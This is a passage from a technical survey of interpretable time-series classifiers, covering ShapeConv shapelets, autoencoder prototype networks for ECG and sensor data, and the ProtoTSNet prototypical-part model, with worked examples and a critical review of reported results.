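Treating a filter as a shapelet raises a problem of its own, because a filter multiplies and sums where a shapelet measures distance. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CNN Kernels Can Be the Best Shapelets*, worked out exactly how the two operations are related. For a shapelet $s$ and a window $x$ of the same length, expanding the squared distance gives

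$$\lVert s-x\rVert^2=\lVert s\rVert^2+\lVert x\rVert^2-2\,s\cdot x.$$

The last term contains the dot product $s\cdot x$, which is the output of a convolutional filter with weights $s$. Taking the minimum over all windows $x_j$ and moving the factor −2 outside turns the minimum into a maximum:

$$\min_j\lVert s-x_j\rVert^2=-2\max_j\Big[s\cdot x_j-\tfrac12\big(\lVert s\rVert^2+\lVert x_j\rVert^2\big)\Big].$$

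A shapelet distance is a convolution minus a term for the squared norms, followed by max pooling (keeping the largest value) and multiplication by −2, which the later layers can absorb. The distance here is a sum of squared differences, without the division by length used earlier.

The norm term matters a great deal. The table applies the filter (1, 2, 1) to two windows.

| Window | Dot product | Norm term | Difference | Squared distance |
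|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 12 | 16.5 | −4.5 | 9 |

A plain filter gives a higher output on the flat window (3, 3, 3) than on the exact copy of the shapelet, while the shapelet distance picks out the copy. The shapelet's norm is the same for every window, so a constant can replace it, but the window's norm varies. Z-normalising each window separately would give all non-constant windows the same norm, and the filter and the shapelet distance would then agree on the best match. Normalising the series as a whole does not make the window norms equal.

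Wang and colleagues interpret their filters by taking a higher dot product to mean greater similarity, which is false for the windows in the table. Their plots place each shapelet where its Euclidean distance to the series is smallest, because they consider that distance the easiest for people to understand. They acknowledge that the network doesn't use it. For the series (1, 2, 1, 3, 3, 3), the plot would mark the first three steps, but the filter's largest output comes from the last three. The discriminator can therefore make a filter resemble real data without making it resemble the part of the series that produced its largest output.

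The height of an ordinary filter is also arbitrary. Doubling all its weights and any constant added to its output, then halving the weight on that output, leaves the predictions unchanged but makes the plotted curve twice as tall. Doubling a distance-based shapelet from (1, 2, 1) to (2, 4, 2) changes its distances from the data, so its height is not arbitrary.

### ShapeConv's penalties and starting points

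Qu and colleagues built the norm term into a network layer called ShapeConv, so its filters really do measure distance. That alone doesn't prevent drift, as the shapelet of height 5 showed. They therefore trained the layer, together with a small neural network that turns the distances into a class, on the loss

$$L=L_{\text{cls}}+\lambda_{\text{shape}}R_{\text{shape}}+\lambda_{\text{div}}R_{\text{div}},$$

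where $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the classification loss. The shape penalty $R_{\text{shape}}$ is the squared distance from each shapelet to the closest real subsequence, averaged over the shapelets. It is close to the penalty that Kidger and colleagues had proposed in 2020, and it needs no second network. It is also cheap, because the layer has already computed those distances.

How closely the penalty makes shapelets resemble real data depends on $\lambda_{\text{shape}}$. Qu and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 for each dataset. To get a sense of what those values do in the bump example, we can take one series of each class, hold the shapelet's weight at −1, set the decision threshold midway between the two distances, and find the height that minimises the summed classification loss plus the penalty.

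| $\lambda_{\text{shape}}$ | Height of the trained shapelet |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.98 |
| 0.1 | 3.35 |
| 1 | 2.31 |
| 10 | 2.04 |

The tallest real bump has height 2, so the weakest setting leaves the shapelet almost exactly where it was in the first example. Qu and colleagues chose the setting by performance on validation data (training series set aside for tuning), and Kidger and colleagues lowered theirs until test accuracy stopped improving. Neither group based the choice on how closely the shapelets resembled the data, so the penalty could be weak when resemblance and accuracy conflict.

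The diversity penalty $R_{\text{div}}$ discourages duplicate shapelets. For every pair of shapelets, the program computes $e^{-\text{distance}}$, which is 1 for identical shapelets and nearly 0 for very different ones. It arranges these values in a matrix, and the penalty is the square root of the sum of their squares. Two identical shapelets give a penalty of 2, and two very different ones give about 1.41. When Qu and colleagues trained two shapelets on the Herring dataset without this term, the two converged to similar curves.

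Each shapelet starts as an average of real data. The program assigns the same number of shapelets to each class, cuts the series of that class into that many equal parts, and averages all the windows in each part. This ties every shapelet to a class and a region of the series, but it can blur the shape badly. For example, the four windows of length 2 in (0, 1, 3, 1, 0) average to (1.25, 1.25), a flat line without the peak, so training has to restore the shape.

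### Accuracy, speed and ablations

Qu and colleagues used Herring to compare ShapeConv with the 2014 method at eight shapelet lengths, four of which appear below.

| Shapelet length | ShapeConv | 2014 method | ShapeConv training | 2014 method training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61.3% | 64.1% | 9.20 s | 3.37 h |
| 100 | 67.2% | 60.9% | 9.09 s | 3.20 h |
| 250 | 75.0% | 59.4% | 9.27 s | 2.69 h |
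| 400 | 71.9% | 59.4% | 9.09 s | 1.21 h |

Their headline accuracies, 75.0% and 64.1%, use the best shapelet length for each method. They attribute the difference to long shapelets, which cover the outline's turning points but which the 2014 method failed to train. That method's accuracy is exactly 59.4% at every length from 150 upwards, perhaps because it gives every outline the same label.

Herring has 64 test outlines, so the gap between 75.0% and 64.1% is seven outlines. Reported scores also vary. Qu and colleagues give ShapeConv's average over three runs as 72.4% in two of their tables and 75.0% in another. For the 2014 method, Wang reports 62.5%, Ma 59.4% and Qu 64.1%. ShapeConv is probably better on Herring, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

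The speedup, from hours to seconds, is too large to be noise, but much of it may come from differences in software and hardware. When Wang and colleagues timed the 2014 method on another dataset, the original Java program took 2,323 minutes, and their own version, written in a neural-network library, took 71 minutes. ShapeConv ran on a high-end graphics processor.

Qu and colleagues reported that ShapeConv averaged 85.1% accuracy across 125 UCR datasets, slightly above the 84.2% of Rocket, a fast classifier that uses random filters. When Lee and colleagues ran ShapeConv on all 128 UCR datasets in 2026, it averaged only 74.8%.

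In ablations on a smaller set of UCR datasets, Qu and colleagues removed one component at a time. The full model averaged 87.8%, compared with 86.4% without the diversity penalty and 83.8% with random starting shapelets.

Another variant replaced the neural-network classifier with a support vector machine and averaged 85.4%, a drop of only 2.4 points. Qu and colleagues conclude that the choice of classifier matters little. But this variant also trained the shapelets without the classification loss, so only the two penalties adjusted them after they were initialized from class averages. Much of ShapeConv's accuracy on these datasets may therefore come from starting with class averages and staying near real data, rather than from learning which shapes distinguish the classes.

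Qu and colleagues did not report accuracy without the shape penalty, so its cost or benefit is unknown.

### What resemblance leaves open

Qu and colleagues examined the shape penalty's effect on GunPoint, the gun-or-pointing recordings, using SHAP values, which estimate how much each input value contributed to a prediction. With the penalty, the largest SHAP values lay around the two moments when the actor draws the gun and puts it back, which is also where the shapelets matched. With $\lambda_{\text{shape}}$ set to zero, the filters no longer resembled the data, and the largest SHAP values were mostly early in the recording. This is encouraging, but it is a result from one easy dataset. Qu and colleagues also describe the second model as a standard convolutional network without the norm term, although in their equations setting $\lambda_{\text{shape}}$ to zero removes only the penalty.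 It is therefore unclear whether the difference came from removing the penalty or the norm term.

In a larger experiment, Qu and colleagues used ShapeConv as the first layer of a recurrent network (one that reads a sequence step by step) to detect seizures in brain recordings. A few of the layer's 2,688 shapelets looked like waveforms from medical textbooks, but this is weak evidence that the network's predictions depend on those shapelets. The penalty pulls every shapelet towards some stretch of the recordings, so if the recordings contain textbook waveforms, some shapelets will probably resemble them whether or not those shapelets affect the predictions.

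Shapelets can also match real data that doesn't help tell the classes apart. Qu and colleagues trained ShapeConv without labels to cluster the heartbeats in the ECG200 dataset. When the shapelets started from random values, one ended up matching the right-hand part of the heartbeat, where the two classes look the same. It moved to a useful region only when a person marked the regions that differed and training started from the averages of those regions. *ShapeX* reports a similar problem with ShapeFormer, another shapelet method, whose shapelets mostly matched parts of the series without identifying the ones that mattered for the class.

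None of these penalties depends on how much weight the classifier gives a shapelet. The toy classifier introduced at the start uses a shapelet copied from a training series, so the shapelet's shape penalty would be zero, even though the last value of the series determines the classifier's output.

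## Autoencoder prototypes for ECG and other sensor data

Unlike a shapelet, a prototype in latent space can't be plotted without a decoder or a real example. Networks that train a decoder alongside the classifier usually compare whole series rather than short segments. The label depends on distances in the latent space, but the decoder produces the plotted curve, so a series can be close to a prototype in that space without resembling its curve.

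### From an input to a class

An autoencoder has an encoder $f$, which turns an input $x$ into a latent vector $z=f(x)$, and a decoder $g$. The two are trained together so that $g(z)$ reproduces $x$. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Oscar Li, Hao Liu and colleagues added a classifier that takes $z$ as its input. For handwritten digits, their encoder compressed 784 pixels into 40 numbers.

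The network also stores $m$ prototypes $p_1,\dots,p_m$, which are vectors of the same length as $z$. Gradient descent adjusts them along with the other parameters. For each input, the network computes the squared distance from $z$ to every prototype and passes the distances to a linear layer, which gives class $k$ the score

$$v_k=\sum_{j=1}^{m} W_{kj}\,\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2.$$

The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each $e^{v_k}$ by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. This calculation does not use the decoder.

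In the simplest version, each class has one prototype, with a weight of −1 for its own class and 0 for the others, so the model predicts the class of the nearest prototype. Suppose an input lies at squared distances of 0.1 and 5 from the prototypes of classes A and B. The scores are −0.1 and −5, and the probability of A is 99.3%. If the squared distance to B's prototype were also 0.1, the probability of A would be 50%, although the input would match A's prototype just as well. A display would normally show A's prototype, but nearly all of the difference between the scores comes from the distance to B's.

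Li and colleagues also learned the weights during training. They used 15 prototypes for the ten digits, and for 14 of them, the most negative weight belonged to the digit that the decoded picture resembled. Judged by its picture alone, the exception was a 2, but its weights were −4.82 for 7, −4.14 for 8 and only −2.69 for 2. They suggested that the three classes share this prototype, because hiding the tail of the 2 leaves a 7 and joining two of its ends makes an 8.

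### What each term of the loss prevents

The training loss has four terms:

$$L=E+\lambda R+\lambda_1R_1+\lambda_2R_2.$$

$E$ is the usual classification loss, the average of $-\ln$ of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The others, for $n$ training inputs, are

$$R=\frac1n\sum_{i}\lVert g(f(x_i))-x_i\rVert^2,$$

$$R_1=\frac1m\sum_{j}\min_i\lVert p_j-f(x_i)\rVert^2,\qquad R_2=\frac1n\sum_{i}\min_j\lVert f(x_i)-p_j\rVert^2.$$

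The reconstruction term $R$ stops the encoder from discarding details that the decoder needs to reconstruct the input. $R_1$ pulls each prototype towards its nearest training case. Without it, a prototype could settle in an empty part of the latent space, where the decoder has not been trained and may output anything. $R_2$ pulls each training case towards its nearest prototype, so that every group of cases has a prototype nearby.

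For example, suppose the latent space is a line and the training cases lie at 0, 1 and 10. Prototypes at 0 and 1 give $R_1=0$, but $R_2=27$ because the case at 10 has no prototype nearby. Prototypes at 0.5, 10 and 100 lower $R_2$ to about 0.17, but $R_1$ rises to about 2,700 because the prototype at 100 is far from every training case.

Li and colleagues tested the two terms on rendered pictures of cars from 11 angles. Without $R_1$, the decoded prototypes didn't look like cars. Without $R_2$, some prototypes were near-duplicates, and the set didn't cover the data. The full network classified 93.5% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 94.2% for a version with no decoder or prototypes. On the digits, it scored 99.22%, practically the same as an ordinary convolutional network.

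A low $R_1$ is weaker evidence than it seems that the prototypes are close to training cases. Halving every latent coordinate and every prototype while multiplying the weights $W$ by four leaves the predictions unchanged but reduces $R_1$ and $R_2$ to a quarter of their values. A prototype is therefore close to a training case only relative to the distances between training cases.

### Slow heartbeats, paused breathing and spoken digits

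Gee, Garcia-Olano and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Deep Classification of Time-Series Data with Learned Prototypes*, applied this design to time series. They found that when classes overlap, as they often do in medical data, the prototypes tend to move to extreme cases at the edge of the data. They therefore added a diversity penalty,

$$\mathrm{PDL}=\frac{1}{\log\!\Big(\frac1m\sum_{j}\min_{i>j}\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert^2\Big)+\varepsilon},$$

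where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The sum averages the squared distances between neighbouring prototypes. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, an average of 7.4 gives a penalty of 0.5, and an average of 1.1 gives 10.5, so crowded prototypes cost more. The logarithm makes the penalty level off slowly as they spread out.

The formula fails if the average is below 1, because the logarithm is then negative. An average of 0.9 gives −9.5, which lowers the loss more than any well-spread arrangement could. This may never have happened, since the latent vectors had more than 500 coordinates and distances between such vectors are usually large.

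Gee and colleagues tested the network on ECGs, breathing signals and speech. The ECGs came from preterm infants, whose hearts often slow down suddenly (bradycardia). The breathing signals came from infants who sometimes stop breathing (apnea), and the speech recordings were of four people saying the digits 0 to 9.

| Task | Data | Prototypes | Accuracy without penalty | Best accuracy with penalty |
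|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradycardia, 3 classes | 2,111 ECG segments of 15 s | 10 | 92.1 ± 0.1% | 93.1 ± 0.4% |
| Apnea, 3 classes | 5,347 breathing segments of 60 s | 10 | 81.4 ± 3.6% | 82.3 ± 3.8% |
| Speaker or digit | 2,000 audio clips | 4 or 10 | – | similar or slightly better |

The gain for apnea is much smaller than the variation between runs. At another setting, which gave every prototype a different nearest neighbour, accuracy on the apnea task fell to 77.1%. Gee and colleagues took their results from the point in training with the best test accuracy, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. The penalty seems to spread out the prototypes on the ECG task, but there is little evidence that it makes the classifier much better.

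The ECG classes depend on heart rate: above 100 beats a minute is normal, 80 to 100 is mild, and anything slower is moderate or severe. Two decoded prototypes showed different forms of the slowest class. In one, the gaps between beats lengthened gradually, and in the other, there was a single long gap. The labels don't distinguish these patterns, so the network learned the distinction on its own. For breathing, a version with eight prototypes included pauses of about six and nine seconds, which belong to different classes.

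Segments that were close in the latent space tended to have similarly shaped heartbeat spikes, even when their heart rates and labels differed. Gee and colleagues saw this as a possible way to study physiology. It also suggests that the distances reflect both spike shape and timing, although only timing defines the classes. This would be expected, because the decoder can't reconstruct the recording without the spike shape. A prototype with a long gap between heartbeats may therefore match a new ECG partly because of its spikes, and the decoded prototype doesn't show how much spike shape and timing each contributed to the match.

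Gee and colleagues saved each segment as an image of its plot, as a clinician would see it, rather than as a row of numbers, and used an image autoencoder. With few prototypes, the decoded images were almost perfect. Adding more raised accuracy but made the images noisy. Gee and colleagues suggested replacing the image autoencoder with a network designed for one-dimensional signals.

### How the picture and the distance come apart

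A decoder can reconstruct its training data perfectly and still mislead, as a small example shows. Suppose every training series has the form $(0,h,0,1,e)$, with a large bump of varying height $h$, a small bump of height 1, and a last value $e$ between 0 and 0.2. The encoder returns $h$ and $10e$. The decoder divides the second number by ten, puts both values back in their original positions and always sets the small bump to 1, so it reconstructs every training series exactly.

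A prototype at the latent point (3, 0) decodes to the curve (0, 3, 0, 1, 0). The table uses sums of squared differences to compare three new series with this prototype.

| New series | Distance from the picture | Latent distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 3, 0, 1, 0.2 | 0.04 | 4 |

The top series lacks the small bump but matches the prototype perfectly, because the encoder ignores it. The bottom series would look almost identical to the picture when plotted, yet it is the worst match of the three. The reconstruction term makes the encoder keep whatever varies in the training data, but it doesn't control how much each detail counts in the distance. $R_1$ doesn't help either, since it is zero if (0, 3, 0, 1, 0) is a training series.

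Decoding a prototype is still useful for seeing which region of the data it lies in. If the decoded picture shows a heartbeat with a long pause and the decoder reconstructs similar recordings well, the prototype probably lies near such recordings. If the picture is unrealistic, the prototype may lie far from any data. But the picture can't show which of its features made a new recording match the prototype.

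In the car example, all 11 decoded prototypes had the same average colour, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network treats colour as unimportant. They may be right, because a decoder trained on squared error will draw an average colour if the latent vector contains no colour information. But a prototype in the middle of a group of differently coloured cars could also decode to an average colour. An unusually coloured car would then be further from the prototype, so colour would affect the distance.

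*Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (2025) reports experiments on this gap, using only images of handwritten digits. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the learned prototypes with random vectors and kept them fixed while training the autoencoder and the final weights. Accuracy was about the same, and the random vectors still decoded to sharp digits. This is probably because $R_1$ and $R_2$ also act on the encoder, which can move the training cases towards a fixed prototype. A sharp decoded image is therefore poor evidence that the prototype itself was learned from the data.

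In another experiment, the network distinguished the digit 0 from all other digits with 99.83% accuracy, using four fixed prototypes copied from a deeper network. One prototype decoded to a clear 0, but its weights favoured the "others" class by 66% to 34%. The network still correctly classified the 12 test images closest to it, all of which were zeros.

The preprint's conclusion that a picture of a zero was driving predictions for the opposite class goes too far. The final layer multiplies each weight by a distance, so a prototype adds almost nothing to any score for the images closest to it, and the other three prototypes must have decided those cases. The experiment does show that a convincing picture can suggest the wrong class. Copied, fixed prototypes are unusual, but the prototype that looked like a 2 in Li's network had a milder form of the same problem after ordinary training.

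### Typical faults in a gearbox

Chen, Dong and Peng (2024), in *Interpreting What Typical Fault Signals Look Like via Prototype-matching*, used the design to diagnose faults in a planetary gearbox. Their data had 190 vibration samples for each of 11 classes (ten faults and normal running). They first converted each sample into a spectrum, which gives the vibration's strength at 1,024 frequencies. A decoded prototype can therefore show which frequencies are typical of a cracked gear but not when they occur.

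The network had one prototype per class in a 64-dimensional latent space, and its final-layer weights started from the nearest-prototype rule. The loss added a fifth term to Li's four to reward distance between prototypes. This term is the negative of the average squared distance from each prototype to the nearest other one, so unlike Gee's penalty, it doesn't change sign when prototypes are close.

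Chen and colleagues report that the decoded prototypes removed noise and brought out subtle features that experts find hard to see. We would expect the decoder alone to remove noise, because it can't predict random noise from 64 numbers and reduces its squared error by outputting something close to an average. The clean spectrum may be useful to an engineer, but the classifier may still use information that the decoder left out. The decoded prototype also couldn't show by itself which frequencies made a sample match it, so Chen and colleagues added Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method based on gradients.

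### Real heartbeats in place of decoded ones

Another option is to drop the decoder and show the training case closest to each prototype. *Prototype Learning for Medical Time Series Classification via Human–Machine Collaboration* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this in PahNet, which classifies single heartbeats. PahNet's encoder is a recurrent network that reads the heartbeat in both directions and takes a weighted sum over the time steps. The network turns each distance $d$ to a prototype into a similarity, $e^{-d}$, so a close prototype contributes more to the scores than a distant one, unlike in Li's design.

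Xie and colleagues cut 8,528 ECG recordings of 30 to 60 seconds into about 122,000 heartbeats. The table gives accuracy for separating normal rhythm from atrial fibrillation, and for a three-class task that adds other rhythms. ProSeNet and ProtoryNet are earlier recurrent networks with prototypes.

| Model | Two classes | Three classes | Three classes, after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with attention, no prototypes | 93.2% | 82.3% | – |
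| Convolutional network, no prototypes | 92.8% | 81.1% | – |
| ProSeNet | 89.2% | 80.6% | 83.8% |
| ProtoryNet | 87.3% | 77.1% | 81.3% |
| PahNet | 90.6% | 81.0% | 84.1% |

The last column comes from the human part of the method. Ten volunteers from the laboratory, after some training on ECGs, looked through heartbeats that were far from every existing prototype and picked out representative ones. Experts then approved the best as new prototypes, and the network was trained again. Xie and colleagues show nine prototypes chosen this way.

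Editing raised PahNet's accuracy by 3.1 points, but it also raised ProSeNet's by 3.2 and ProtoryNet's by 4.2, so the benefit isn't specific to PahNet. It may not come from human judgement either, because the edited networks had more prototypes and more training, and no experiment tested extra prototypes chosen by a program. The data also appear to have been split randomly by heartbeat, in which case beats from one person's recording could be in both the training and test sets.

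Cardiac experts agreed that the prototypes made medical sense. Those for atrial fibrillation lacked the P wave, the small bump before the main spike, and had irregular ripples instead. But the clearest sign of atrial fibrillation is irregular spacing between beats, which a network that receives one beat at a time can't use. Xie and colleagues list this as a limitation.

A real heartbeat contains no details added by a decoder, but the latent distance may still depend on only some of its visible features. More recent ECG work has also moved towards real examples. For instance, *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) learns prototypes without labels and then replaces each one with an encoded piece of a real recording, a step called projection.

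### Sketches as prototypes

Ghods and Cook (2022) designed *PIP* to show sketches instead of signals, on the grounds that most people can't read signals. Before training, a user draws a small sketch for each class, such as a figure climbing stairs. The network keeps Li's encoder and prototype layer but replaces the decoder with a generator, which learns to turn each encoded series into the sketch for its class. After training, the generator turns every prototype into a sketch. A prototype between two classes may produce a blend of two sketches, which at least shows that the network places it near the boundary.

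PIP was tested on phone-sensor recordings of six activities, engine signals with and without a fault, and spoken Arabic digits. The table gives the test errors, including those of ResNet, a deep convolutional network.

| Dataset | PIP | PIP without the generator | ResNet | Rocket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activities | 10.2% | 10.7% | 4.4% | 10.7% |
| Engine faults | 15.5% | 16.3% | 8.0% | 5.5% |
| Arabic digits | 4.7% | 5.0% | 0.4% | 2.9% |

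Removing the generator hardly changed the error, so the part of the network that produces the explanation contributes very little to classification. Removing $R_2$, however, raised the error on activities to 53.8%.

Ghods and Cook also asked 35 people, ten of them clinicians, to work out a model's prediction from its display. They were right 90% of the time with PIP's sketches, 79% with a decision tree and 35% with prototypes drawn as waveforms. Nobody got the right answer from the waveforms for Arabic digits. This is a serious problem for the idea that people can understand a plotted prototype without further explanation, at least for signals they don't normally read.

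The study measured how easily people could read off the predicted class. PIP showed a similarity score above each sketch, so participants only had to find the highest score and name the picture below it. A drawing of someone on stairs doesn't show which movement in the sensor data led to the match. Participants rated the decision tree slightly higher than PIP for trust, although 24 of the 35 chose PIP as the most interpretable.

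### Drawing sleep prototypes without a decoder

*Prototype-based sleep micro-structure learning for explainable and robust multimodal recognition* (Gagliardi, García Ciudad and colleagues, 2026) compares different ways of drawing the same prototypes. Its network, ProtoSleepNet, assigns sleep stages to 30-second windows of brain, eye-movement and muscle recordings. It replaces each encoded window with the nearest of a fixed set of prototypes, then predicts the sleep stages from the resulting sequence. Two windows with the same prototype are therefore interchangeable for the rest of the network, so the prediction depends much more closely on the prototypes than in Li's design.

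Gagliardi and colleagues trained the prototype network on more than 10,000 recordings from ten datasets. With 15 prototypes, it was as accurate as SeqSleepNet, a similar network without prototypes, and it did best with 65. When they forced SeqSleepNet to use prototypes extracted after training, its accuracy fell by about 10%.

ProtoSleepNet has no decoder, so the researchers tried three ways to show what a prototype represents. They picked the closest real windows, adjusted random noise until it matched the prototype, and made the same adjustment starting from a real window that was already close. They then measured how well each result matched the prototype inside the network (fidelity), how realistic it looked (plausibility) and how little it depended on the dataset (stability).

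Real windows were realistic by construction but had lower fidelity. Signals made from noise matched the prototype better and were the most stable, but many looked nothing like real sleep. Gagliardi and colleagues explain that a prototype encodes only some physiological features, and the others can take any value without changing the distance. The top row of the earlier toy table showed the same effect, where a signal matched a prototype very well but looked quite different from the data. Adjusting a real window gave fidelity similar to starting from noise and produced more realistic signals, and they recommend this method for clinical studies. But the realism comes partly from the starting window, so some of what a clinician sees may have no effect on the match.

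## Prototypical parts taken from training series

A network does not need a decoder if each prototype is the encoding of a real piece of training data, because a program can plot that piece directly. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) applied this principle to image classification in a network called ProtoPNet. Its encoder turns a photograph of a bird into a 7 × 7 grid of latent vectors, and the network compares each prototype, a single vector, with all 49 of them. The explanation pairs a patch of the new photograph with a patch of a training photograph, for example the heads of two clay-coloured sparrows. Because prototypes represent parts of an image, a bird's head and wing can match different ones. On 200 bird species, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 3.5 points below to 2.9 points above that of the same encoder without prototypes, depending on the encoder.

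Małkus and colleagues adapted this design to multivariate time series in ProtoTSNet. Its explanations show a marked segment of the new recording beside one from a training recording.

### Keeping the channels apart

ProtoTSNet's encoder delays mixing the channels because a sensor channel may contain only noise. It makes several copies of the input, usually 32, and in each copy a random mask keeps a share $r$ of the channels and sets the rest to zero. With ten channels and $r=0.5$, each copy keeps five. A grouped convolution then applies separate filters to each copy, reducing it to a single row of $T$ latent values that depends only on the channels kept in that copy. Finally, a mixing layer replaces the 32 values at each time step with 32 weighted sums of them.

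Each copy contains $r$ times the total number of channels, rounded down, which has odd effects when there are few channels. For Libras, a dataset of hand movements with two channels, Małkus and colleagues selected $r=0.9$. The rule then leaves one channel, so each copy would contain only the horizontal or only the vertical position. For EthanolConcentration, with three channels and $r=0.25$, the rule would leave none, so the released code may round differently.

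The masks also give each channel an importance score. For channel $m$, it is

$$I_m=\sum_j\Big|\sum_i \delta_{im}\,w_{ij}\Big|,$$

where $\delta_{im}$ is 1 if mask $i$ keeps the channel and 0 otherwise, and $w_{ij}$ is the mixing weight from row $i$ to mixed row $j$. Małkus and colleagues warn that a large $r$ can inflate these scores. The formula can also miss an important channel. Suppose one copy keeps channels A and B, another keeps B and C, and the mixing layer subtracts the second row from the first. The weights are 1 and −1, so A and C each score 1, while B scores 0 because its weights cancel. But if the filters compute A + B for one copy and C − B for the other, the mixed row is A + 2B − C, and B has the largest influence of the three. The score depends only on the masks and the mixing weights, not on what the filters do. It also describes the network as a whole, so it can't tell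 a reader which channels mattered for a particular prototype.

### From latent distance to class score

A prototype of length $L$ is a block of 32 × $L$ latent numbers. The network slides it along the latent series $Z$, computes the squared distance to the block $\tilde Z$ at every position, and keeps the highest similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(P,Z)=\max_{\tilde Z}\,\log\frac{\lVert\tilde Z-P\rVert^2+1}{\lVert\tilde Z-P\rVert^2+\varepsilon}.$$

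ProtoPNet uses the same formula. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero and sets the highest possible score. The values below use $\varepsilon=0.0001$.

| Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 0.11 |

The score rises steeply as the distance approaches zero, so one match at a squared distance of 0.01 counts for more than six matches at a squared distance of 1 combined. The closest prototypes can therefore add the most to a class score, whereas in the autoencoder networks they added almost nothing.

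The score for class $k$ is a weighted sum of all the similarities. Before training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, with one prototype each, and a recording lies at squared distances of 0.1 from A's prototype and 1 from B's. The similarities are 2.40 and 0.69, so class A scores 2.40 − 0.35 = 2.05 and class B scores 0.69 − 1.20 = −0.51. Because of the negative weights, A's score is higher the less the recording resembles B's prototype.

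### Clustering, separation and projection

The encoder first trains for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) as part of an autoencoder that learns to reconstruct its input. Małkus and colleagues then discard the decoder and train only the prototypes and the mixing layer for another 50 epochs. Next, they run four cycles, each consisting of joint training of the whole network, projection, and a refit of the final weights.

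Joint training reduces the classification loss together with two terms from ProtoPNet:

$$L_{\text{clst}}=\frac1n\sum_i\min_{j\in\text{own}}\min_{\tilde Z}\lVert\tilde Z-P_j\rVert^2,$$

$$L_{\text{sep}}=-\frac1n\sum_i\min_{j\in\text{other}}\min_{\tilde Z}\lVert\tilde Z-P_j\rVert^2.$$

The clustering term is low when every training series has some stretch close to a prototype of its own class, and the separation term is low when series are far from the prototypes of other classes. Unlike the penalties on learned shapelets, the separation term uses class labels, so it discourages a prototype that copies the spike found in every heartbeat. But Małkus and colleagues gave separation only a tenth of the weight of clustering.

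Projection replaces each prototype with the nearest latent stretch of a training series. In ProtoPNet, the search covers only training cases from the prototype's own class:

$$P_j\leftarrow\arg\min_{\tilde Z\in\mathcal Z_j}\lVert\tilde Z-P_j\rVert,$$

where $\mathcal Z_j$ contains every latent stretch from that class. For example, take a prototype at the latent point (2.3, 0.9), with real stretches of its class at (2, 1) and (3, 0). Their squared distances are 0.1 and 1.3, so the prototype moves to (2, 1). From then on, the vector in the calculation is the encoding of a known stretch of a known recording, and the program can plot the original measurements.

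This move can change the scores a lot. For a new recording that encodes to exactly (2.3, 0.9), the similarity drops from 9.21 to 2.40 after projection. This is one reason to refit the final weights after every projection. In the refit, a penalty shrinks the negative weights, so the decision depends more on what a series resembles than on what it doesn't.

Chen and colleagues proved that projection leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only a little and the top two class scores are far enough apart. For $m'$ prototypes per class, and with negative weights set to zero, the required gap is

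$$2m'\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big),$$

where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that governs how far the prototypes may move. The product inside the logarithm is always above 2. With ten prototypes per class, the gap must therefore exceed $20\ln 2$, or about 13.9, which corresponds to odds of a million to one between the two classes. Less confident predictions may well survive projection, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

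Projection makes a prototype resemble real data more reliably than any penalty or decoder, because the plotted curve is real data. However, a match may not depend on that curve alone, since the encoding of a segment may also depend on time steps outside it.

The fact that a prototype is a real piece of a training series is poor evidence that training found anything useful. Song and colleagues drew 1,000 random latent vectors, assigned some of them to diagnoses at random, and projected each onto the nearest real piece of ECG with that diagnosis. They used a fixed encoder from an existing ECG model and trained only a simple classifier on similarities to these pieces. On recordings labelled for structural heart disease, the AUROC was 0.788. AUROC is the probability that a random recording with a diagnosis scores higher than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Prototypes from a clustering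 algorithm did no better, at 0.785, and a classifier that used the encoder's output directly reached 0.802, so most of the accuracy evidently came from the encoder.

### A test with a known answer

Małkus and colleagues first tried ProtoTSNet on artificial data with four classes, three channels and 100 time steps. Saw-tooth and rectangular patterns distinguished the classes, but only in two channels during the first 40 steps. The other 60 steps were random. The network had one prototype per class, each 20 steps long and therefore short enough to fit inside the informative region.

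The network classified every test series correctly, and the useless channel received a low importance score. All four prototypes overlapped the informative region, but the one for class 3 also covered a substantial stretch of random signal. Małkus and colleagues explain that a small piece of the informative region was enough to tell the classes apart, so training did not push the prototype to centre on that region.

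This is a serious flaw for someone reading the explanation, because the marked stretch contains both evidence and noise, and the display doesn't separate them. The error is visible here only because the researchers planted the patterns themselves. Małkus and colleagues expect prototypes to focus better on real data, where the irrelevant parts vary between recordings. That is plausible, but the irrelevant steps in this test were also random, and the prototype still covered them.

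### Accuracy and part length on the UEA archive

On the 30 UEA datasets, ProtoTSNet had an average rank of 3.90 among eight methods, where 1 is best. Rocket came first with 2.73, followed by LITEMVTime, a convolutional network with post-hoc explanations, at 3.03. The two other methods with built-in explanations did worse than ProtoTSNet, with a shapelet transform averaging 4.43 and PETSC, which finds frequent symbol sequences, averaging 5.30.

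Małkus and colleagues describe ProtoTSNet as competitive with Rocket. Their significance test, which requires a rank difference of about 1.9 for eight methods and 30 datasets, found no significant difference between ProtoTSNet and Rocket, but it also found none between ProtoTSNet and the shapelet transform or PETSC. ProtoTSNet's ranking also benefits from four datasets on which Małkus and colleagues ranked Rocket last because it failed to finish within the available computing resources. On the other 26, Rocket was more accurate on 19, ProtoTSNet on six, and they tied on one. On the atrial fibrillation recordings described at the start, ProtoTSNet scored 33.3%, the same as guessing among three classes, although Rocket scored only 6.7%.

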